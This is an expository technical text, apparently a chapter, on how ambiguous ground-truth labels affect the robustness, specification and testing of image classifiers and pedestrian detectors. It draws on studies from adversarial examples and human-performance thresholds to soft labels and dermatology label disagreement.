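The argument so far has assumed that a permitted perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies perturbations that change it. Familiar adversarial examples, called sensitivity-based in the paper, change the classifier's output although people still see the same thing. In an invariance-based example, people see something different but the output stays the same. For instance, changing 20 pixels in one image turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and classifiers trained to ignore such changes still label it a 3.

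Tramèr and colleagues altered images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each image, their program found the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

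| Largest change per pixel | How the images were made | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original digits | 0% |
| 0.3 of the range from black to white | By program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | By program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The original digits were hardly ambiguous. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

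The researchers then tested a network that another team had certified at 87% accuracy for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 images made by a program, 96% of the network's answers matched the original label, as expected of a robust network. Only 63% matched the label people gave the changed images, and for the images made by hand only 12% did. The proof was mathematically sound, but it wrongly assumed that no change of up to 0.4 alters the digit.

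This is a severe test because 0.4 is a very large change. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn every black-and-white digit into the same uniform grey. The CIFAR-10 results above are for changes of up to 0.008, which rarely turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had made networks robust to large changes. But they also found that networks trained to resist even small changes, below 0.1, agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did.

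Tramèr and colleagues point out that in any dataset with small objects, a perturbation of small ℓ2 size is enough to hide one. Suppose a person at dusk is 3 pixels wide and 8 tall, and differs from the background by 5% of the brightness range in each of the three colour channels. Erasing the person changes 72 values by 0.05 each, which is a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.05 × √72 ≈ 0.42. If a classifier's answer for the frame with the person is certified against perturbations up to size 0.5, it must give the same answer for the frame without them, so it is guaranteed to be wrong on one of the two frames.

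A better measure of distance would solve this problem if it assigned a larger distance to every change that matters to people than to any change that does not. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had one could classify a new image by taking one known example of each class and finding the nearest. Choosing a safe perturbation size therefore needs human judgement about what the perturbed images show, and experiments on human vision can supply some of that judgement.

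### A plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the same effect in CIFAR-10 photographs, changing each value by up to 8/255. They measured how often networks still classified the images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A stronger attack might succeed where these failed, so the results do not certify robustness. Their best network got 93.68% of the ordinary images right and 73.71% of the attacked ones, about three points more than the previous record.

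To estimate how far this could go, they also trained networks of eight sizes on artificial images of varying number and quality. They fitted a curve in which the error falls as the networks and datasets grow but never drops below a constant. On this curve, robustness levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as they used to train their best network. Extrapolating this far can easily be off by several percentage points, but the result suggests that larger networks alone won't bring robustness close to 100%.

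To find out why, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, the three people would average 90.46% on the whole test set and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

The researchers classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or vehicle. Others no longer showed any clear object, so their correct label was no longer settled. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

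The close match between the two figures near 90% is suggestive, but the panel had only three researchers, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not the people, who might do worse on images made to fool them. The evidence that some attacked images no longer fit their labels is stronger, because each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

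In 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best result against attacks at this size and repeated the forecast of a plateau near 90%. Certified robust accuracy, which requires proof, is much lower, and the highest figure at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%. Ambiguity explains little of the gap between 40% and 74%, which has to do with what software can prove and what networks can learn. It matters more for the last ten points, where a perfect score would require a network to label a picture "horse" when people no longer see a horse in it.

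### A contest without doubtful images

Another way to deal with images whose labels are in doubt is to exclude them, as *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) does in its proposed contest between attackers and defenders. Defenders submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and may abstain. Attackers may submit any image, with no limit on perturbation size, and win if the classifier is confidently wrong. Since there is no original image whose label could carry over, people have to judge what each submission shows. An image counts only if the annotators unanimously agree that it is a bird or a bicycle.

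This filter removes the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found. If an attacker changes an image of a bird until it looks like a bicycle, the annotators label it "bicycle", and the classifier must too. If the result looks like neither, the filter discards it, so a defender never loses because of a label that people cannot settle.

If a classifier survives a contest that counts only images every annotator labelled alike, this shows only that the attackers found no such image that the classifier got confidently wrong. The result doesn't cover images on which even one annotator hesitated. A pedestrian detector could pass and still label every ambiguous dark shape at dusk a "post" with 99% confidence, because none of those shapes would have counted.

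Ambiguous images can also pass a unanimity requirement when attackers can try many times. If an attacker submits ten different images that 80% of people would call a bird and 20% a bicycle, the chance that a panel of five is unanimous on at least one of them is about 98%. The classifier may then be marked wrong for a label that one person in five would have given. A larger panel lets fewer such images through, but it also removes more of the images that a car has to deal with.

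## Writing requirements from what people can recognise

Engineers can specify part of what a detector must do, even though nobody can write a condition on pixel values that picks out exactly the images with a car. If frost on the lens does not stop people from recognising a car, it should not stop the software. This requirement needs no definition of "car", because engineers can check it by comparing the software's answers before and after a change to the image. Experiments with people determine how large a change the software must tolerate.

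Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed this kind of partial specification because full requirements for machine-learned perception may not be feasible. It sets out which outputs should change when the image changes and which should stay the same. If a pedestrian moves to the left in the picture, the box around them should move too, but the class should not change. If someone adds noise too faint to see, no output should change. The researchers added such noise to a street photograph and ran an object detector, YOLO v4, on both versions. In the noisy version, it labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original. Both changes break the rule, although the second corrected a mistake.

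### Measuring visual change

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu and colleagues turned the proposal into requirements that software can check. They needed a measure of how strongly a change affects what people see. The settings of an image filter do not provide one, because the same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one unreadable. Their measure, called visual change, compares the two versions directly:

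Δᵥ = 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image, and Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives a change. It is 1 for a perfect copy, so Δᵥ runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for complete loss. A separate formula predicts whether people can see the change. Δᵥ suits noise, blur and changes in brightness or colour, but it does not cover a parked car hiding a cyclist's legs.

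The researchers used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to decide which image changes to test. Of the 50 image transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary smoothly. The researchers kept one per hazard, which left eight: shifts in the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise (random speckle).

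About 2,000 people then saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures from ImageNet, and five people judged each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by the amount of visual change and looked for the point where people first did significantly worse than on the originals. Software must tolerate all changes up to that point.

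### Two requirements and their thresholds

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that a classifier must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, as long as the visual change stays below the human threshold. Checking this requires knowing the images' correct labels.

Prediction-preservation concerns only whether the label stays the same when an image is altered. For alterations within the requirement's own threshold, a classifier must keep the original label at least as often as it does for images that have barely changed. The test images need no labels, so a team can run this check on raw footage.

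Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with ResNet50, a standard classifier, on three photographs and six brightened copies. It labels one of the three originals and two of the six copies correctly, so its accuracy is one third on both sets and it satisfies correctness-preservation. But it fails prediction-preservation, because only five of the six copies get the same label as their original, compared with all three of the least altered copies. Since a classifier that is wrong two times out of three can satisfy correctness-preservation, a project also needs a requirement for accuracy on unaltered images.

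For frost, the thresholds are 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for predictions. The table gives all the values for recognising cars in ImageNet pictures.

| Transformation | Correctness threshold | Prediction threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
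| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

People can evidently recognise a car in an image that has lost most of its visual information, as measured by VIF. But the thresholds apply only to one task and one kind of image. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, both frost thresholds drop to 0.61. A team building a pedestrian detector would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians.

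### What the tests of 13 classifiers showed

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was very strict. A classifier passed only if there was 95% confidence that its accuracy had not fallen at all. When they added Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, and the standard deviation of the difference was 0.61 points. With that much spread, ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, which would be more than 100%.

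Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost at most about half a point of accuracy within the human thresholds, while those trained on CIFAR-10 lost between 0.8 and 8.0 points. Checking both requirements revealed differences that accuracy alone would not show. Under JPEG compression, for example, one of the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers had the second-smallest loss of accuracy but was the worst at keeping its labels.

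### From classifying to detecting

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to detectors by splitting the task into finding an object and naming it. Precision, the share of detections that are right, splits in the same way:

precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of naming what the detector found

If neither factor falls when the image changes, the product cannot fall, so a detector that meets both partial requirements also meets the whole requirement. But a detector can meet the whole requirement without meeting both partial ones. For example, if finding drops from 0.90 to 0.88 while naming rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the product rises from 0.72 to about 0.75, even though the detector fails the requirement on finding.

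People may be able to find an object in frost too heavy for them to name it. *Reliability Requirements*, a page of the study's supplement, therefore sets the threshold for detection at the lowest of the thresholds for the parts of the task. The experiments with people covered only frost and brightness, according to *Human Experiment*, another page of the supplement.

Separating the task of finding an object from that of naming it can reveal differences between detectors with the same overall score. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 for people, but they differed in how far they met the requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.77 for finding and 0.84 for naming, and the other scored 0.81 for finding and 0.73 for naming. The split also helps when people cannot settle a label. Annotators can draw a box around the dark shape at dusk without knowing what it is, so a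 project can still require the detector to find it.

### Objections to a human baseline

These requirements don't apply above the thresholds, so in frost heavier than 0.91 a classifier can switch from "pedestrian" to "post" and still pass. If the label of the original picture is undecided, correctness-preservation has no ground truth to use, and prediction-preservation only requires the classifier to keep its first guess. This gap is deliberate, since the 2020 proposal was meant to specify only a subset of the minimal expected behaviour. A project can add requirements for the remaining images, such as a rule that the classifier must report doubt. But the experiment cannot show at what point people become unsure, because participants had to choose "car" or "not car" and could not answer "I can't tell".

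Averages also hide individual images that become impossible for people to settle with less visual change than most. Suppose that 25 images have about the same visual change, five people judge each one, and 95% of judgements are normally correct. If people are right only half the time on one of those images, expected accuracy falls only to 93.2%, and a statistical test at the usual 5% level will miss the drop more than three times out of four. Hu and colleagues checked their thresholds on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found similar curves, which shows that the average is reproducible but not that it holds for each image.

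Small objects make this worse, because each picture gets a single score for visual change. Frost that leaves a nearby car obvious can hide a distant pedestrian in the same frame. A team could reduce the problem by setting separate thresholds for small objects and asking more people about images near the threshold.

The most serious objection is that a machine's failure may be unacceptable even when people fail too. A car with radar, several cameras or a few seconds of video may be able to tell a person from a post when someone who glimpses one photograph cannot. Hu and colleagues imposed a time limit to compare people and machines fairly, but this lowers the standard further, because annotators can take as long as they need.

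Networks sometimes do better than people even with a single image. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 7,718 people for 14 kinds of image corruption. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range from a clear picture to a destroyed one, and the gap was widest for blur. But when Gaussian noise raised the visual change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people, so those images still contained evidence that people could not use in 200 milliseconds.

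The human threshold therefore works best as a minimum. If a car's sensors provide more information than a photograph does, the project can set a higher threshold, as long as it has some other source of ground truth, such as later frames.

### Starting from the scene

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, derive ground truth from possible scenes instead of from viewers. They point out that robustness proofs in effect use labelled data as the specification, which defines the correct answer only for the labelled images.

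Their alternative has three parts: a set S of relevant states of the world, a model g of the camera that gives the images each state can produce, and a function λ that gives the true answer for each state. The ground truth for an image x is then a set:

f̂(x) = { λ(s) : s is in S and x is in g(s) }

If a person and a post can both produce the dark shape, its ground truth is {person, post}, the set of every answer that might be true. Yang and Rinard count the worst case, so either answer is an error because the other might be true. Their algorithm guarantees a classification only where the set has one member and the network provably gives that answer. This approach identifies image-based ambiguity without any votes.

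They tested the approach on a network that estimates a camera's position from 32-by-32-pixel pictures of an idealised road. They divided the possible positions and angles into 960,000 cells and calculated the range of images and outputs for each, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors. They proved that the estimate of the camera's sideways position is never off by more than 12.66 units on a range of 80, and is off by less than 2.65 units in 99% of cases.

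That road has only two variables and an exact camera model, while a real street has far more variables and no exact model of how it looks through a camera in fog. The method also assumes that λ gives one true answer for every state, so it cannot handle the construction worker, whose class people cannot settle even when they know the full state.

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, come closer to accepting several answers. Developers list "affinity sets", groups of labels that a classifier may treat as interchangeable, such as "highway" and "pasture" for satellite images that show both. A classifier meets their requirement on an image if its few highest-scoring labels all belong to one affinity set and every small change to the image leaves the same labels at the top, in any order.

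A street project could put "pedestrian" and "rider" in one set and keep "post" out of it. But the set applies to every image, so the classifier could switch between "pedestrian" and "rider" even when the difference is obvious.

### Sorting images by whether to answer

*VisAlign*, a 2023 dataset by Lee, Kim and colleagues, specifies whether a classifier should answer at all. Its ten classes are mammals, including humans, and its public test set has 900 images in three groups.

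| Group | Images | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Must-act | Ordinary photographs, animals in unusual places, photographs with adversarial noise | Name the animal |
| Must-abstain | Other objects, mixtures of two animals, close relatives such as donkeys, drawings and sculptures | Abstain |
| Uncertain | Photographs that the researchers cropped or corrupted to varying degrees | Match the spread of people's answers |

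For each of the 200 uncertain images, 134 people chose one of the ten mammals or "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". Lee and colleagues chose 134 people to keep the margin of error in each answer's share of the votes below five percentage points, but they assumed that each answer would get about one vote in eleven. When the votes split evenly between two answers, the margin is almost nine points. The last option also combines two different answers, because someone who clearly sees a truck and someone who sees only a grey blur would both choose it.

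The researchers compare people's answers with a classifier's output using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 60% of people say "tiger" and 40% abstain, a classifier that is certain of "tiger" has a distance of 0.47 from their answers.

Lee and colleagues combined five types of network with eight methods of abstaining. On the uncertain images, the average distances ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, and no combination did well in all three groups. A separate score penalises a classifier for naming the wrong animal or for naming one when it should abstain. The best combination by this score still made 257 such errors on the 900 images. Networks first trained on ImageNet did much better. The best of them made 66 errors, and another had a distance of 0.26 on the uncertain images. Part of this gain may be due to familiarity, because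 many of the test pictures also come from ImageNet.

VisAlign mostly leaves out definition-based ambiguity. Lee and colleagues chose mammals because biologists have defined them precisely, and rejected "automobile" because a dictionary definition of the word could include trucks. They also set a rule that a drawing of a zebra does not count as a zebra. Even among the uncertain images, people hesitated between two or more animals in only 8.5% of cases. In most of the others, they hesitated between one animal and abstaining.

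Lee and colleagues also reply to the objection that machines should try to see more than people. As a picture gets darker, it eventually contains nothing that could identify the animal, so a right answer is just luck. They would test for superhuman vision separately, after a classifier has passed the safety test, much as drug trials check for toxicity before benefits. Their reply is convincing for a black picture, but less so for the noisy images on which networks beat people, or for a car with radar. Their score partly allows for such cases, because a classifier that correctly names an animal most people cannot recognise gets neither a reward nor a penalty.

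### Specifications from inside the network

Engineers can also look for a specification in the network itself. In many networks, each artificial neuron is either active or inactive for a given image. Software can record which neurons are active, and which are inactive, for nearly all the training images of one class. The specification is then that every image producing this pattern should get that class. Verification software can try to prove that this always happens, or that no image can match the patterns of two classes.

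A pattern can cover many images that nobody has labelled, while a robustness proof covers only images close to labelled ones. But the pattern still depends on how people labelled the training images. If annotators guessed whether wheelchair users were riders, the pattern for "rider" reflects those guesses. A proof that the patterns for "pedestrian" and "rider" never overlap shows that the network separates the two classes, but not whether the boundary is in the right place.

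### One cyclist, eight requirements

Suppose a labelling rule counts anyone with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian. A cyclist is sitting on her saddle at a red light, and a parked car hides her feet. Her label is undecided, although a view from the other side would settle it. The table compares what each approach requires, and whether a classifier could pass by consistently giving her the clearly wrong label "post".

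| Approach | What it requires for the cyclist | Can a steady "post" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preservation | Nothing, because she has no ground truth | Yes |
| Prediction-preservation | The same label before and after a tolerable amount of frost or blur | Yes |
| Finding objects, as a separate requirement | A box around her in both versions | Yes |
| Labelled data as specification | The annotator's guess, for her image and its close neighbours | No |
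| Possible true answers (Yang and Rinard) | A single possible class, which she does not have | No, and neither can any other label |
| Affinity set of "pedestrian" and "rider" (Leino and Fredrikson) | No switch to a label outside the group after a small change | Yes, if "post" itself is stable |
| Human answers (Lee and colleagues) | A spread over "pedestrian", "rider" and abstention like that of people's answers | No |
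| Activation patterns | The class whose pattern her image matches, if any | Yes, if it matches the pattern for "post" |

Requirements that check only consistency allow the worst answer. The approach based on possible true answers has the opposite weakness, because it treats "rider" and "post" as equally wrong, although the two mistakes are very different for a car. If the software confuses a rider with a pedestrian, it may misjudge how fast she will set off, but if it labels her a post, it will not predict that she will move.

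A project could combine parts of these approaches for her. The detector would have to draw a box around her and label her "pedestrian" or "rider", but never "post", whenever the frost is light enough for people to see that someone is there. Nobody would need to know where her feet are to check this. The project would need a new experiment to find the frost threshold, since the existing one is for cars.

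If the labelling guide later says that anyone on a saddle is a rider, her set of possible true answers shrinks to one. The team would need new votes from people and new activation patterns, because the existing ones depend on the old definition. Prediction-preservation would not change, because it does not depend on what "rider" means.

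## Testing a classifier when some answers are unsettled

A tester needs a count of pedestrians to calculate a miss rate, even though a project can write requirements for the cyclist at the red light without knowing where her feet are. In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 objects. Annotators agree that 900 of them are pedestrians, and the detector misses 9 of those. The labels of the other 100 are undecided, so each may or may not be a pedestrian. The detector flags 60 of these as pedestrians and leaves 40 unflagged. The miss rate depends on how the tester treats the 100 undecided objects.

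### Four ways to score an undecided object

The tester can drop these objects, mark them as regions where neither a detection nor a miss counts, use the majority vote as the label, or score the detector against soft labels. For the last two, suppose several annotators voted on each object, and most of them chose "pedestrian" for 42 of the flagged objects and 8 of the unflagged ones. Suppose also that the share of votes for "pedestrian" averaged 60% among the flagged objects and 35% among the unflagged ones.

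| Treatment | Miss rate | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 9/900 = 1.0% | The detector misses 1% of the pedestrians whom annotators can identify |
| Mark regions that do not count | 9/900 = 1.0% | The same, and detections in those regions are not false alarms |
| Majority vote | 17/950 = 1.8% | The detector misses 1.8% of the objects that most of these annotators call pedestrians |
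| Soft labels | 23/950 = 2.4% | The detector misses about 2.4% of pedestrians, if vote shares are correct probabilities |

Dropping doubtful cases can remove most of a test set. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) starts with 716 cases that three dermatologists had each labelled, and keeps the 318 whose photographs all three considered good enough to grade. A score on those cases does not cover the other 398, although patients will keep sending such photographs. The researchers then had to use the public data to match each diagnosis to a dermatologist, which left 78 cases. Doctors had been less confident about these 78 than about the 240 removed at this step, so a filter can also make a test set harder.

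In object detection, an object stays in the picture even after its label is dropped. If the tester deletes only the boxes, the detector's 60 flags on undecided objects all become false alarms. The tester can avoid this by excluding the regions around those objects from scoring. *MOTChallenge* (Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark for software that follows people through videos. The targets are upright people, including cyclists and skaters. A second group, called distractors, covers "people-like objects whose exact classification is ambiguous", and software neither gains nor loses points for tracking them.

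The distractors include mannequins, pictures and reflections, but also real people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass. Excluding them from the score is a fair way to compare tracking programs, since no program loses points over a disputed case. But for a car, someone lying in the road after a fall is one of the most important people to detect, and a program that never reported such people could still get a perfect score. Dendorfer and colleagues note that the right classification can depend on the application, so a car project would need its own list of distractors. The project should also record why each region is excluded, because being unable to tell whether something is a person is a very different reason from knowing that the person is sitting.

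A majority vote gives almost every object a label. Exact ties were rare in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, where annotators voted a second time with the classes in a new random order to avoid bias from the first round. But majority voting treats a 6 to 5 vote the same as an 11 to 0 vote. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the ground truth is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If 55% of experts would call an object a pedestrian, a new expert matches the majority label 55% of the time and a coin toss 50% of the time. Scores on such objects are therefore a poor measure of a detector's skill.

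Soft labels preserve the disagreement between annotators. In the example, each unflagged object counts as 0.35 of a miss on average, which adds 14 misses to the original 9. Teams often turn soft labels back into single labels by choosing a cut-off. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which looks for pedestrians that a dataset's annotators overlooked, includes those with a soft label of at least 0.5 in its widest count. Its clear examples have a soft label of at least 0.8 and are at least 40 pixels tall, and it describes those between 0.5 and 0.8 as somewhat ambiguous. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the number of pedestrians in the test set, and so the miss rate, even though the detector stays the same.

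### How far the miss rate can move

Each treatment gives a single figure, but the true miss rate could lie anywhere in a range. It is lowest, at 9/960 (0.94%), if the 60 flagged undecided objects are pedestrians and the 40 unflagged ones are not. It is highest, at 49/940 (5.2%), if the reverse is true. More generally, if a detector misses m of n agreed pedestrians, flags f undecided objects and leaves u unflagged, its miss rate lies between m/(n + f) and (m + u)/(n + u).

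A detector can narrow this range by flagging every undecided object. Its miss rate is then at most 1%, but up to 100 of its flags may be false alarms, and braking for a false alarm can also kill. Any answer the detector gives for an undecided object is wrong under one of the two possible labels. If the tester counts both misses and false alarms, the total for the 1,000 objects is between 9 and 109 errors, or 0.9% to 10.9%. Even a detector that found all 900 agreed pedestrians could still make as many as 100 errors. Comparing outputs with labels therefore cannot by itself establish an overall failure rate far below the share of undecided labels.

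Safety targets are often far below the rate of undecided labels. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) discusses a target of less than one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours, applied separately to missed dangers and imaginary ones. Most wrong labels would not be safety-critical. But suppose a car passes 60 possible pedestrians an hour, 1% of them have undecided labels, and a wrong answer would be dangerous for only one in a million of those. The labels would then leave 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous cases an hour unsettled, which is 600 times the target. According to the paper, a team would need more than a billion hours of driving to check the target without further assumptions. Labelling all that footage would still not show whether the car meets the target, because the footage would contain undecided objects too.

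### Labels that are accurate on average

High average label accuracy is no reassurance here. Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, gives a formula for labels with two classes. Suppose that two readings of the instructions give different answers on a share D of the inputs, and that the labels are right only half the time there. If the labels have an error rate e everywhere else, their overall error rate is

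D/2 + (1 − D)e

With D = 2% and no errors elsewhere, 99% of all labels are correct, but those on the disputed 2% of images are no better than chance. If the disputed images show distant shapes at dusk, the test set provides no evidence about how well a detector handles them.

On a disputed input, a classifier can match at most one of the two readings, so its error rates under the two readings add up to at least D, the share of inputs that are disputed, and at least one of those rates is D/2 or more. More labels from the same source do not help if they would look the same under either reading, because the classifier cannot learn from them which reading the designer intended. Anahtarci's example is an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe that does not say whether sarcasm counts. A labelling guide that leaves out wheelchairs has the same gap.

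The study covers language models that label data from written instructions, not images or human annotators. Its method measures ambiguity for one model, prompt, probability threshold and input distribution at a time. Paraphrasing the prompt for a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, changed the lower limit on the error from positive to zero. The study therefore does not estimate D for street images. However, the formula is plain arithmetic and applies to any two-class labels, so there is good reason to report label quality separately for darkness, distance and partly hidden people.

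### Pruning ambiguous pedestrians

If some labels are little better than coin tosses, it seems sensible to remove them from the training data as well. Schwirten and colleagues tested this on EuroCity Persons, using their estimated ambiguity scores. They trained one detector on all the data and another without the objects that scored 0.65 or more. They then tested both on the complete test data and on versions pruned at 0.65 and 0.5. The detector was a lighter version of Pedestron, a leading system on this benchmark, and each training run took about four days on one graphics card.

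Pruning the training data raised precision and slightly lowered recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. The researchers examined the mistakes and found that ambiguous training examples had contributed to false detections. The benchmark's main measure is the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over settings that allow different numbers of false detections. By this measure, the detector trained on pruned data did better on every group of pedestrians except those who were 40% to 80% hidden. Recall also fell most for that group. Hidden people tend to have high ambiguity scores, so pruning had removed a disproportionate share of them.

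Schwirten and colleagues recommend pruning "especially for safety-critical applications", as the last of four steps. The first three are to simplify the labelling rules, measure the ambiguity and inspect examples at several thresholds. If pruning makes some kind of pedestrian too rare, the team can collect more data or create altered copies of the remaining images. A team can also save money by estimating which objects are highly ambiguous and not annotating them. Pruning the training data also lowered the detector's log-average miss rate, meaning that it missed fewer people on average at the same number of false alarms. A developer could therefore lower the detector's confidence threshold to recover some of the lost recall.

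That trade does not work for partly hidden people, such as children stepping out between parked cars, because the log-average miss rate itself got worse for them. The thresholds also remove objects that most annotators would call human. With ten annotators, an object with six "yes" answers, three "no" and one "cannot tell" scores 0.7 and is removed at the 0.65 threshold. An object with seven "yes" and three "no" scores 0.6 and is removed at 0.5.

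Pruning the test data is harder to defend than pruning the training data. It improved every measure for both detectors, although neither detector had changed. A team that prunes its training data needs the full test set to measure any resulting loss in performance. The experiment covered one dataset and one type of detector, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### How doctors check a disputed label

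Unlike street datasets, medical imaging datasets often have a reference that does not come from the picture. If doctors disagree about a photograph of a skin lesion, they can examine a tissue sample under a microscope.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, used such references to study hard images. They trained five kinds of neural network on a public collection of magnified skin photographs. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have had no more than about three in common. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the hard images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

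| Measure | Images all networks got right | Images all networks got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matches the reference | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Cohen's kappa with the reference | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |
| Melanomas that the majority recognised | 90% | 53% |

(Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance as Cohen's does, but works for more than two people.)

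Wrong reference labels probably do not explain the difference, because tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 hard labels whose source the researchers could trace. Poor image quality explains part of it, even though the researchers had excluded images the dermatologists considered too poor to diagnose. These figures describe a selection of unusually difficult images, not ordinary practice.

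A majority vote can also put wrong labels in a test set. The hard images with a majority diagnosis included 58 melanomas, and the dermatologists' majority called 18 of them ordinary moles. If the test set had used the majority's diagnoses as labels, networks that mistook those 18 melanomas for moles would have been scored as correct.

A biopsy supplies much better evidence than a photograph, but someone still has to interpret it, and specialists can disagree. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens differentiating cutaneous high-grade squamous proliferations*, six specialists in skin pathology examined tissue from 73 cases to distinguish a type of skin cancer from common warts. All six agreed on 43 cases, and they split three to three on five. In another four, most of them favoured a wart, but the reference label was cancer.

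Some disagreement disappears with expertise. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence* measured doctors' agreement on nail disorders using AC1, a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. It was 0.46 among doctors in training, 0.64 among qualified dermatologists and 0.80 among nail specialists. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the pattern suggests that many of these images are hard to label rather than unsettled.

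Hospitals and researchers also use adjudication panels, in which experts discuss a case until they agree on a label. This can remove many slips, as the study of retinal images suggested. But adjudication cannot supply information that the image lacks, as Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, so a panel that agrees on "melanoma" may still be guessing.

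### Scoring against uncertain diagnoses

Stutz and colleagues asked how to evaluate a classifier when the experts' answers remain uncertain. Their data cover 419 skin conditions, with three ordinary photographs per case and ranked lists of possible diagnoses from several dermatologists. An older method gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If one doctor lists haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and then melanoma, and another lists only melanoma, haemangioma gets 1 point and melanoma 1.5. The method then treats melanoma as the only right answer, even though one more list could reverse the order.

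The researchers instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 plausible sets of shares for each case. If melanoma comes first in 600 sets and haemangioma in 400, the "annotation certainty" is 0.6. They scored a classifier against the top diagnosis in each set and averaged the scores. How much the sets differ depends on how much the evaluator trusts the doctors. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so the researchers reported results for a range of levels.

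In one case, the opinions of six dermatologists supported haemangioma and melanoma almost equally. One classifier's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, so a patient would get no warning about cancer. Another classifier's three suggestions included both. If haemangioma were the single ground truth, both classifiers would be correct. Under one of the two statistical models, however, the first classifier's list contained the top diagnosis in 70% of the sets, and the second's did in all of them.

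At least a quarter of the cases had an annotation certainty well below 1. At a medium level of trust, a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets of shares, and the older method usually overestimated accuracy. The classifiers' ranking also changed when the researchers checked second and third choices. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) found that lists of possible labels, tuned on majority votes to include the right answer 72% of the time, fell short of that target by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own annotations.

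Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. This undermines a common safety figure, accuracy on high-risk cases, because nobody can say exactly which cases are high-risk. A miss rate for riders has the same problem if annotators cannot tell which people are riding.

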